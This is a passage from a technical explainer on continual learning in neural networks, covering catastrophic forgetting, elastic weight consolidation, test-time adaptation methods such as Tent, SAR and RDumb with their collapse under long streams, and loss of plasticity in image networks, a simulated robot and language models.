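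They illustrated this with a network that knew about several birds and fish and then had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. Training on the penguin alone damaged what the network had learned about other animals. When training mixed the penguin with the other animals, the network learned about it more slowly but kept what it knew about the others. The account also fits patients with damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories and may lose recent ones but often keep much older ones.

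In 1997, French built a pair of networks along these lines, and Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset separately built another. In each pair, one network learned new material, the other stored old material, and the two exchanged pseudopatterns. Both pairs forgot gradually. This shows that two memories can solve the problem, but French left open whether the brain needs two memories for this purpose and whether it has anything like pseudopatterns.

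### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed a method in 2017 that stores no old examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and makes the important weights harder to move. While learning task B, the network minimises

L_B + (k/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − w_A,i)²

Here w_A,i is the value of weight i after task A, and k sets the overall strength of the protection. The importance Fᵢ measures how much the network's predictions on A change when that weight changes slightly. It is the squared slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weight, averaged over A's inputs and the answers the network would give. The penalty acts like a set of springs, each pulling a weight back towards its old value with a stiffness of k × Fᵢ.

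In the two-weight network, if the errors have a variance of 1, Fᵢ is simply the square of the input to weight i. Task A has the input (1, 0), so F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. For task B at 45 degrees, the full loss is

¼(w₁ + w₂)² + (k/2)(w₁ − 1)²

The second term is zero only when w₁ = 1, and the first is then zero only when w₂ = −1. For any positive k, training therefore ends at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. The first steps of training on B lower both weights, but the spring pulls w₁ back to 1 while w₂ continues to −1.

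Rotating both inputs by 45 degrees makes A's input (0.71, 0.71) and B's (0, 1), without changing the angle between them or the difficulty of the problem. The weights after A are (0.71, 0.71), and the solution to both tasks is (1.41, 0). To reach it, the first weight must rise as the second falls. But B's input to the first weight is zero, so training on B doesn't move that weight, and its spring holds it at 0.71. B pulls the second weight towards 0, while that weight's spring pulls it back towards 0.71.

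| Strength k | Prediction on A (target 1) | Prediction on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

No value of k solves both tasks, because task A depends on the sum of the two weights and EWC protects each weight separately. With a penalty based on how pairs of weights act together, training would reach (1.41, 0), but a network with a million weights has about 500 billion pairs to record.

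Weights behind confident predictions can also get too little protection. In a network that predicts the probability p of a yes, such as Google's click model, Fᵢ is p(1 − p) times the squared input, so a weight behind a prediction of 0.99 gets about 1/25 as much protection as one behind a prediction of 0.5. This is reasonable for small changes, which hardly affect a confident prediction, but a large enough change can still reverse it.

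Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Protecting all the weights equally preserved those tasks but prevented the network from learning later ones. With EWC, the network learned each new task and kept most of its accuracy on the old ones.

They also trained an agent on ten Atari games, switching repeatedly between them. Without EWC, the agent never played much more than one game well at a time. With EWC, it could play several, although ten separate networks, each trained on one game, did better. The agent also had a small set of weights for each game and a component that inferred which game it was playing, so EWC alone didn't have to prevent all the interference.

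### When nobody names the task

Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias showed in 2019 how much the result depends on what the network has to infer. They divided the ten handwritten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and trained a network on one pair at a time.

In task-incremental learning, the network was given the pair each image came from and only had to choose between two digits. EWC scored about 99 per cent. In domain-incremental learning, the network wasn't given the pair, but the possible answers were the same for every task: the first or second digit of the pair. EWC scored about 64 per cent. In class-incremental learning, the network had to identify the digit from all ten. EWC scored about 20 per cent, no better than a network without protection, whereas replaying generated images gave about 91 per cent.

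A network that recognises only the last two digits scores 20 per cent. While it trains on 8 and 9, every correct answer is an 8 or a 9, so it can reduce its loss by making those answers more likely for any image. EWC resists changes that would damage the network's earlier ability to tell a 2 from a 3. But the network has never had to tell a 2 from an 8, so EWC has no such ability to protect. Replay puts 2s and 8s in the same training data, so the network has to learn to tell them apart. Kirkpatrick's scrambled digits avoided this problem because every task used the same ten answers.

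Penalties can still help when the network knows which task it faces. A machine often reports which product it is making, and a translation system can usually identify the language of a sentence. These are task-incremental problems, on which EWC did nearly as well as any method. But a customer-service model that learns new kinds of request each month must tell them apart from the old kinds, so its developers should test it on old and new kinds together.

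### Separate weights for separate tasks

Since interference comes from shared weights, another remedy is to share fewer of them. In the early 1990s French modified training so that each input strongly activated only a few units in the middle layer, which reduced the overlap between the units that different inputs activated. This worked when there were few patterns to learn. Later research found that this sparse coding can make networks worse at generalising to new examples.

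Overlap does less harm in a domain with regular patterns. French cites 1993 work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington, who trained networks on a random sample from such a domain before teaching them new items. The new items resembled what the networks had already learned, and catastrophic forgetting disappeared. This is some reason to expect large pretrained models to forget less than McCloskey and Cohen's network, which started from random weights, but only when the new material follows the old patterns.

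A stricter approach gives each task its own weights. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods. One, PackNet, trains a network on the first task, removes the least important weights and retrains the rest. It then freezes the retrained weights and uses the removed ones for the next task. Another, Piggyback, keeps all the original weights fixed and learns which of them to switch on for each task.

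Freezing the old weights doesn't prevent forgetting if the new ones also affect predictions on old inputs. In the rotated two-weight example, suppose we freeze the first weight and train only the second on B. The second weight falls from 0.71 to 0, and the prediction on A drops to 0.5. PackNet avoids this by switching off later-added weights when it runs an earlier task. This reproduces the old answers exactly, but the task must be identified for each input.

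The network can also run out of free weights. If each task permanently takes half of those remaining, only about 3 per cent are left after five tasks. Adding new weights for each task avoids this limit, but the model keeps growing. Chen and colleagues note that strong separation between tasks weakens the transfer of knowledge from one to another. A network with entirely separate weights for French and Spanish could not use its knowledge of one to learn the other.

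Jiang and colleagues divide a language model by kind of thinking instead of by task. They sort instructions into six categories, such as memory, analysis and creation, from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. For each category, they find the weights with the largest average gradients. A classifier then assigns each new instruction to a category, and training changes only that category's weights. After 1.4 million instructions, this method had the highest average score of those compared on five benchmarks of programming, examination questions and mathematics.

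The six sets of weights overlapped by less than 0.002 per cent. This is less surprising if the sets are small, because small sets share few weights even by chance. Two random sets that each hold 1 per cent of a model's weights will share about 0.01 per cent of all the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues caution that the separation does not prove the sets function independently.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Successive tasks can still overwrite each other if they share the same additional weights. Kim and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3.2-1B this way, and its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 77 to 89 percentage points on average. On a set of banking queries, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to the layers beneath the output, whose separation of the classes fell by 1.9 points instead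 of 3.7. But new training also improved the separation less, by 2.7 points instead of 6.1.

### Erased or not expressed

A wrong answer does not show whether the weights still contain what the network learned. In the original two-weight example at 0 degrees, learning B returns the weights to (0, 0). If the network also started there, it is now identical to one that never learned A, so the old knowledge is gone. At 45 degrees, the weights end at (0.5, −0.5) and the prediction on A is 0.5, so the network would start relearning A with half the original error.

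Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for such a head start in the addition network. After training on the ones and then the twos, it got only 12.5 per cent of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones again, together with the threes, which it had never practised. It got 86.3 per cent of the ones right within three passes and 97.5 per cent within five.

During those five passes, the network did about as well on the threes, so much of the speed of that recovery may have come from general experience with addition. An advantage for the ones emerged only over the first 25 passes, and this difference is better evidence that the network had retained something specific to them. A control network learned both sets from scratch with equal ease.

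Hetherington and Seidenberg also used a larger model that had learned to pronounce 2,897 words. Twenty rounds of training on "pint" made it worse at "tint", which has a similar spelling but a different vowel sound. Two rounds on "tint" then brought its error on that word below the original level.

Forgetting is sometimes more complete. French reports that later studies found networks that lacked this advantage in relearning, and describes a possible parallel in rats. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8, which suggests that they had completely forgotten the original delay. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch quickly between them.

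A 2025 study of "spurious forgetting" in language models separated recovery from relearning more clearly. The researchers taught a model facts about a group of invented people, then facts about a second group. Its accuracy on the first group collapsed early in the new training. When they retrained it on questions about half of the first group, its answers about the other half recovered too. The retraining contained no facts about that other half, so the model must have kept what it had learned about them but lost the ability to use it when answering questions.

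Retraining only the output layer is a more direct test, and Kim and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy of their generative language models that way. The amount recovered depended heavily on the data. Two of the datasets tested whether models could identify the relation between people, places or organisations in a sentence. On one, models trained without protection against forgetting recovered almost fully, but on the other they stayed about 44 points behind models trained on all the tasks together. The lower layers had lost a great deal in the second case, which is obscured when the two results are averaged.

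High accuracy after such retraining can also overstate how much the model retained, because a pretrained model may support a good classifier for a task it has never trained on. In a separate test on models built for classification, training on a task raised a newly fitted classifier's score by less than 5 points on average, so most of that classifier's success came from pretraining. The evidence is stronger for the unprotected generative models. Kim and colleagues retrained the output layer both before and after training on a task, and the training still added 71 points on average.

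In these tests, the output layer could adapt separately to each task before being evaluated on it, which a deployed model usually can't do. Kim and colleagues therefore also retrained the output layer once for all the tasks seen so far, using roughly one stored example per class and leaving the layers below unchanged. This raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 23.8 points across four combinations of dataset and training method. Even a very small store of old examples can make some of the lost abilities usable again.

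## An image classifier that adapts without labels

A deployed image classifier may receive photographs with fog, camera noise or motion blur that its training data lacked. These change the images but not their correct labels, so a single set of weights could in principle handle both clear and foggy images. Correct labels are rarely available after deployment, so test-time adaptation updates the network using only the unlabelled images it has to classify. Accuracy often rises within a few hundred steps, but if the updates continue, errors can build up until the network gives nearly every image the same label.

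### Tent

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values that pass through them. For each feature, the layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Normally μ and σ come from the training data. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog turns every value x into x/2 + 2. The mean is now 7 and the standard deviation 1. An image that would have had a value of 12 in clear weather now has 8. With the old statistics, the network computes (8 − 10)/2 = −1. With statistics taken from the foggy images, it computes (8 − 7)/1 = 1, the same result as without fog.

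Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recomputed these statistics on each batch of new images and then adjusted γ and β, which make up less than 1 per cent of the network's weights. The adjustment is a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the classes, and p is the probability the network gives to each. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions were more often right, and because stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the error.

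The ImageNet-C test applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs from 1,000 classes. Tent's error rate on it was 44.0 per cent, a record at the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for recomputing the statistics alone. On the harshest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller test with ten classes, recomputing the statistics cut the error from 40.8 to 17.3 per cent, and the gradient steps cut it further, to 14.3. Most of that reduction therefore came from recomputing the statistics, which doesn't use the network's own guesses.

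Tent also failed in some of the original tests. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3 per cent of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8 per cent. It also did not help on newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which differ from the originals in ways that nobody has precisely identified.

### How lower entropy can produce more errors

In a network with two classes, the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is its score minus the score of the second class. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so a descent step of size s adds s·z·p(1 − p) to z. If z = 0.4 and s = 1, z rises to 0.496 and p rises from 0.599 to 0.622, whether or not the first class is correct.

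With a label, the two cases would get different updates. The step would add s(y − p) to z, where y is 1 if the first class is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the first case, where y is 1, z would rise to 0.80. In the second, where y is 0, z would fall to −0.20, which would switch the prediction to the correct class.

Labels change because all images share γ and β. If each image had its own weights, lowering entropy would only increase the network's confidence in its existing labels. For example, suppose half the images belong to class A and have a score of a, while the other half belong to class B and have a score of −a. Training can change only b, a shift added to every score. With s = 1, each step adds the average of z·p(1 − p) over all the images to b.

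When the classes are far apart, this adaptation repairs the damage. Suppose a = 2 and fog adds 0.5 to every score, so A images score 2.5 and B images score −1.5. The B images pull b down with a force of 0.224 and the A images pull it up with a force of 0.175, so b returns to zero over many steps.

If heavier fog makes the classes harder to tell apart, a might be 1. When b starts at 0.1, the A images score 1.1 and pull b up with strength 0.206, while the B images score −0.9 and pull it down with strength 0.185. The shift therefore grows by about 10% at each step. Every image still gets the right label for 22 steps, but on the 23rd, b passes 1 and the network labels all the B images A. From then on every image pulls b up, so the network can't recover, even though its entropy has fallen throughout. The pull z·p(1 − p) is strongest at a score of about 1.54, so a small shift shrinks if a is above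 this value and grows if a is below it.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Entropy minimisation was stable under moderate noise, but under the most severe noise the network came to assign nearly all images to one class. Its gradients spiked as the collapse began, then shrank almost to nothing because its predictions had become so confident that there was almost no entropy left to reduce.

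They also showed that Tent depends heavily on well-mixed batches. If a batch contains only dogs, subtracting its mean removes much of what the dogs have in common, including evidence that they are dogs. On severely corrupted images sorted by class, a standard ResNet-50 got 18.0 per cent right without adaptation and 2.1 per cent with Tent. When the images arrived one at a time, Tent's accuracy was 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

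Confident mistakes are only part of the explanation. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) removed every image that the network initially classified correctly and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 points when Tent used all the images. An update can help even when all the predictions it uses are initially wrong, which the two-class example can't reproduce.

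Press and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy by how the network represents the images internally. Lowering entropy draws the images into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to training images of the same classes, and accuracy rises. With more steps, the clusters usually keep tightening but drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls. An operator without training data can't measure that drift, but can count how many images' predicted labels change during adaptation. Press and colleagues gave more weight to changes in confident predictions and used this count to estimate accuracy on 23 datasets without using their labels, with an average error of 5.75 points.

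### EATA, CoTTA and SAR

Researchers later tried to keep the quick gains while preventing the collapse. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, which updates on only some of the images. It skips images whose predictions have high entropy, because their gradients are unreliable, and images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. The second filter saves computation and should also slow a collapse, because a network that has lately predicted "dog" for most images will skip more images that it confidently labels "dog". Adapting to corrupted images lowered accuracy on clear ones, so EATA also penalises changes to important weights, as elastic weight consolidation does.

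CoTTA, another method from 2022, trains the network on labels averaged over several altered copies of each image. At every step, it also resets a random 0.1 per cent of the weights to their original values. Over 1,000 steps, each weight has a 63 per cent chance of being reset at least once.

SAR, the method that Niu and colleagues proposed in 2023, also skips images with high entropy. For the remaining images it minimises

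max E(w + ε), over all ε no longer than ρ

where E is the entropy, w the weights and ε a small disturbance to them. In practice, SAR finds the nearby weights with roughly the highest entropy, computes the gradient there and applies it to the real weights. This favours flat regions, where one bad step does little harm. SAR also restores the original values if average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

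On severely corrupted images sorted by class, a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, scored 29.9 per cent without adaptation, 47.3 with Tent and 58.0 with SAR. In a test that added SAR's parts one at a time, entropy minimisation alone scored 47.6 per cent. Adding the filter raised this to 53.1, adding the search for flat regions raised it to 54.5, and adding the reset raised it to 58.2. The reset made a difference only on images corrupted by snow or frost, where it more than doubled accuracy. *Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 extension of SAR, adds penalties meant to also stop the network's internal features from collapsing.

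A simpler safeguard is to discard each update after one image, as a method called MEMO does. This prevents errors from accumulating, but it also discards any useful changes. MEMO scored 39.1 per cent in the same test of the transformer. With a ResNet-50, it took more than 15 hours to process 50,000 images, compared with about two minutes for SAR.

### Longer streams and RDumb

Most early tests of these methods were too short to reveal a slow collapse. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) therefore built a longer benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. Every image has two corruptions, and one gradually fades as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. The team first tested an unadapted ResNet-50 on 463 million corrupted images so they could keep the difficulty steady throughout a run.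 The benchmark has 27 runs, which cover every combination of three levels of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orderings of the corruptions.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
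| EATA without its weight penalty | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues tested seven existing methods that update weights by gradient steps. All except EATA became less accurate than the network that never adapted, at two or more of the three levels. Recomputing only the statistics never reduced accuracy below that network's. This method starts afresh with every batch, so a bad batch doesn't affect the next one.

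EATA's success did not extend to a vision transformer, which scored 42.0 per cent on the medium level without adaptation and 38.5 per cent with EATA. Making EATA's penalty on weight changes 50 per cent stronger lowered the score further, to 27.8 per cent. In a separate run on a ResNet-50, the weights became unusually large only well after accuracy had collapsed, so a penalty on large changes may act too late.

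RDumb keeps EATA's two filters, drops its penalty and returns the network to its original state every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It had the highest accuracy of all the methods on the ResNet-50, and on the transformer it scored 50.2 per cent at the medium level. Resetting works because the network adapts faster than it collapses. On corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy is therefore lower for a short period after each reset.

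The interval matters little as long as it isn't too short. On the tuning data, resetting every 125 steps gave 42.1 per cent, every 1,000 steps 46.7, and every 2,000 steps 46.4. Resets also restore the network's original accuracy on clear images. But resets rely on the correct answers staying the same. An ad-click model reset to last year's weights would lose what it had since learned about changes in users' tastes.

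### Resets on demand

Resetting the network on a fixed schedule can discard a good adaptation or leave a bad one in place. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) replaces the schedule with two drift detectors. One tracks the running mean and standard deviation of the entropy, and triggers a reset when a new value lies more than k standard deviations from the mean. The other does the same for the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's current predicted probabilities are from a reference for its past ones.

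The second detector can catch changes that the first misses. If the reference probabilities for two classes are 0.1 and 0.9 and the new prediction reverses them, the entropy stays the same but the KL divergence is 1.76. After an alarm, RDumb++ either restores the original weights or moves the current weights part of the way back to them. With a half reset, a weight that has drifted from 1.0 to 1.6 moves back to 1.3.

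Mishra tested a ResNet-50 on nine streams of medium difficulty, each with a million images. Average accuracy was 41.6 per cent with RDumb, 44.2 with the entropy detector and full resets, and 43.8 with the KL detector and full resets. Partial resets gained less than 0.1 points on average. The entropy detector helped most when corruptions changed fastest, beating RDumb by 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 when they changed slowest.

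The best average gain, 2.6 points, is smaller than the 3 to 5 points stated in the paper's conclusion. Mishra also chose k from results on the same benchmark, and raising it from 2.5 to 3 lost 1.4 points, more than half the gain. The streams were shorter than the original 7.5 million images, so they are a weaker test of slow collapse. Slow collapse may also be the hardest kind for these detectors to catch, since a running average gradually adjusts to the network's worsening predictions.

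Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, look for collapse more directly. Their method, ASR, measures how far the predictions in each batch concentrate on a few classes, and resets layers when this exceeds its running average. It resets more layers when the excess is larger, starting with those nearest the output because earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt them first. ASR also pulls important weights back towards a record of their values from earlier in the stream.

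Lim and colleagues added ASR to ROID, a 2024 method that keeps mixing the original weights into the adapted ones. On the hard level of CCC, ROID alone classified 12.5 per cent of images correctly, ROID with RDumb's fixed resets 15.4 per cent, and ROID with ASR 22.2 per cent. In a comparison of ASR's components, accuracy fell from 21.4 to 16.0 per cent when they made it reset every layer each time. Part of ASR's advantage may come from tuning, since they chose its settings on a small sample of the hard level.

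Partial resets have a further advantage when old conditions return. Lim and colleagues repeated the same four corruptions 20 times. With RDumb's resets, repetition barely helped ROID, whose accuracy was 35.6 per cent in the first round and 35.8 in the last. With ASR, it rose from 35.7 to 43.0. When they made the length of each corruption unpredictable on the hard level, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent, while ASR raised it to 21.6.

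Newer methods can still collapse. REM, from 2025, was the most accurate of the methods that Lim and colleagues compared on a vision transformer at the easy and medium levels, but on the hard level it scored 11.0 per cent, below the unadapted network's 14.8. Results also depend on the implementation. With a ResNet-50 on the hard level, Lim and colleagues measured EATA at 0.8 per cent, while the RDumb paper reported 8.7. EATA was well above the unadapted network in the RDumb paper's test but below it in the later one, so it is less clearly the exception than the 2023 table suggests.

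### A few labels and the choice of layers

Even a few labelled images from the new conditions provide an error signal, which entropy does not. The usual approach is to fine-tune the whole network on them, often with a new output layer for the task. But this can damage features that the labelled images don't test.

In a small example, a network computes v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where w₁ and w₂ are pretrained features and v is a new output weight. The correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already set w₁ and w₂ to 1, so only v needs training. v starts at 0, and every labelled example has the input (1, 0) and the target 1.

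If all three weights are trained in small steps, v and w₁ grow together until their product is 1, at v = 0.79 and w₁ = 1.27. The third weight stays at 1 because its input was always zero. The network is now right on the training input but predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for (0, 1). Training only v would have brought it to 1 and made both predictions correct. Fine-tuning all three weights afterward would change nothing, because no error would remain.

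Ananya Kumar and colleagues at Stanford demonstrated this effect in 2022 on ten datasets. Compared with training only the output layer, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on data like the training data but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Training the output layer first and then the whole network was more accurate than full fine-tuning by 1 point on data like the training data and 10 points on shifted data.

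The best layers to update also depend on what has changed. If fog halves x₁ before it reaches the small network, doubling w₁ repairs every prediction, while no change to v can. If the labels swap signs, reversing the sign of v corrects the predictions. In 2023, Yoonho Lee, Annie Chen and colleagues reported the same pattern in deep networks. Across seven real-world tasks, updating only a well-chosen group of layers, which they called surgical fine-tuning, matched or beat updating all of them. Updating the first layers worked best for corrupted images, and updating the last layers worked best for changes in the labels.

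Choosing the wrong layers to update is riskier without labels. Wang and colleagues found that updating every weight to lower the entropy of the network's predictions never improved on the unadapted network, and that updating only the last layer helped at first and then did harm. Updating only γ and β, the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, isn't always best. When a network trained on computer-rendered objects had to recognise real ones, this cut the error from 56.1 to 45.6 per cent, while updating everything except the final classifier cut it to 39.6 per cent.

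More recent results fit the same division between early and late layers. ASR did better on corrupted images when it kept the adapted early layers and reset the late ones. In the language models of Kim and colleagues, where each new task brought new possible answers, mainly the output layer needed retraining.

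## Networks that become slower to learn

Some networks trained on thousands of tasks in sequence learn later tasks less well than the first, although the tasks are no harder and every example has a correct label. This loss of plasticity is severe in small image networks and in networks that control simulated robots. The measured decline is much smaller in language models, and researchers disagree about whether long pretraining makes a model worse at learning or mainly quicker to forget.

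### A long series of image tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into a series of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a six-layer network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 new ones. Between tasks, they reset the output layer and kept the other weights. Since the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder on average.

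On early tasks, the networks labelled up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, which has only one layer of weights. Accuracy declined substantially at every step size, although at some it rose for a while first. In a 2023 preprint, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, but the main text of the final paper gives no percentage for the later task.

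The linear network can't lose plasticity in this test because resetting its output layer resets the whole network. A deep network that only matches the linear network's performance gets no benefit from its other five layers.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 classes of photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset, then 10, and so on up to 100. Training always included the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a decline. Because adding classes made the task harder, Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it began to lose plasticity after 40 classes. With all 100, it was 5 per cent less accurate than the new network.

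Dohare and colleagues also ran tests that needed less compute, using handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. Performance fell whether they changed the scrambling every 10,000 images or every million. It fell less in wider networks, but even those with 10,000 units per layer declined somewhat.

### A robot that has to relearn walking

The same paper describes a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints, rewarded for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction of the floor, so the robot had to adjust its walk. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that limits the size of each update. The robot walked well until the first change in friction, then did worse and worse. Tuning the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

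The robot also failed when the friction never changed. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Its training data still changed because its behaviour kept changing. This dependence makes the result harder to interpret than the image experiments, because a robot that walks badly collects less useful data.

### Dead units, large weights and similar features

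A network starts training with small random weights, but it no longer has them by the 2,000th task. Dohare and colleagues found several changes in the network that accompanied the decline in its ability to learn.

Some units stop responding to their inputs. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. Suppose a unit's total input is x + b, where x always lies between 0 and 1. If a large update moves b from 0.2 to −1.5, the total can never exceed −0.5, so the unit outputs zero for every image. Changing b slightly then doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training can't revive the dead unit. In the digit experiment, up to 25 per cent of units were dead after 800 tasks at one of the step sizes.

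The weights also grow, which can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. Take the loss ½(100a² + b²), where a and b are the errors in two weights. A gradient step of size η multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, a grows in size with each step, so η must stay below that, and each step then reduces b by less than 2 per cent.

Finally, the features inside the network become more alike. If one unit outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three images and another outputs 2, 4 and 6, the second gives the next layer no new information. The network then has fewer distinct features to use when learning a new task.

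Each change could plausibly slow learning, but because they occurred together, we can't tell from their timing how much each contributed. Some standard techniques made the decline worse, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way of computing gradients in a network with several layers. Dohare and colleagues added a step that occasionally replaces the least useful units with new ones, and called the result continual backpropagation. After each update, it revises a usefulness score for every unit:

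new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of |outgoing weights|)

A unit that always outputs 0.5 through outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 ends up with a score of 0.3. A unit that always outputs 2 through weights of 0.01 and 0.02 ends up with 0.06, so the algorithm would replace it first. A dead unit's score falls towards zero.

The new unit gets random incoming weights, like those at the start of training. Its outgoing weights start at zero so that adding it doesn't change the network's predictions. Those zero weights also give it the lowest possible score. The algorithm therefore protects it from being replaced for a set number of updates (100 in the ImageNet experiment and 1,000 in the CIFAR-100 experiment).

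In the CIFAR-100 experiment, each update replaced only a hundred-thousandth of the eligible units, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. Over the roughly 1.05 million updates of training, that rate allows about 5,400 replacements in the layer, more than ten times the number of units it contains.

Continual backpropagation gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. The robot also needed a small amount of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With both, the robot kept learning with little or no loss of plasticity.

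### Weight decay and the cost of resets

Weight decay alone also worked well on ImageNet, where performance kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that only methods that keep adding variety can preserve plasticity indefinitely, since weight decay adds no randomness. But on the robot, weight decay made the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on good behaviour.

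Shrink-and-perturb combines weight decay with small random changes to every weight. It also preserved plasticity on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it only reduced the loss of plasticity.

All of these methods can damage old knowledge. Under weight decay, a weight that current training doesn't use shrinks toward zero. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, it keeps about 39 per cent of its value after 9,537 steps. Shrink-and-perturb also adds noise to that weight. Continual backpropagation leaves most weights alone, but the scores it uses to choose which units to replace reflect only recent data. If a unit helps to recognise trains and the network trains only on animals for 300 updates, the unit's score can fall by 95 per cent, which makes it a likely candidate for replacement.

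Neither image experiment could reveal this loss of old abilities. The ImageNet networks were tested only on their current task, and the CIFAR-100 network continued to be trained on all its old classes. A system that must retain old abilities would need separate tests of them, and probably replay too.

Another approach adds and removes units during training. Kong (2026), in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, reports that networks kept their plasticity when new units were added over time and apparently dead ones were removed at the start of each task. Their overall size stayed nearly constant. This method requires knowing when a new task begins, which may not be clear in a stream of real data.

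Making a network larger helps less. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that larger networks lost less plasticity on simple image tasks, but the problem remained even in networks too large for a single graphics processor.

### Language models and a Vietnamese test

Most of this evidence comes from networks far smaller than a modern language model. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) therefore trained language models of eight sizes at the AI company Zyphra. The models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters (learned numbers), not counting the table that represents individual tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads).

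The researchers trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with English. At the end of each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original, so Vietnamese was new to the model in every test.

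The score is the area under the loss curve during the Vietnamese training, so lower is better. If the area is 3.00 after the first cycle and 3.03 after a later one, the score has worsened by 1 per cent. The area depends on the loss at the start as well as the speed of improvement, so a model can score worse because it begins with less useful knowledge.

Models of every size eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle. The larger models improved at first because training on other languages gave them a head start. The 314-million-parameter model's area fell by more than 1.5 per cent before its learning began to worsen.

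These effects are small, and none resembles the robot's collapse. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the smallest model on Russian and then Vietnamese, the area was 1.7 per cent larger than when they trained it on English first. Model size made a much bigger difference, with an average area 12 per cent smaller for the 27-million-parameter model than for the smallest.

### How the onset grows with size

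To locate the start of the decline more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added tests after the Chinese and German blocks, which prepare a model for Vietnamese about as well as Russian does. They smoothed the results and took the lowest point as the start. The harm from further training begins to outweigh its benefits at this point, so the harm itself may start earlier.

They then fitted a formula for the onset T, counted in blocks of 5 billion tokens, in a model with P parameters:

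T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

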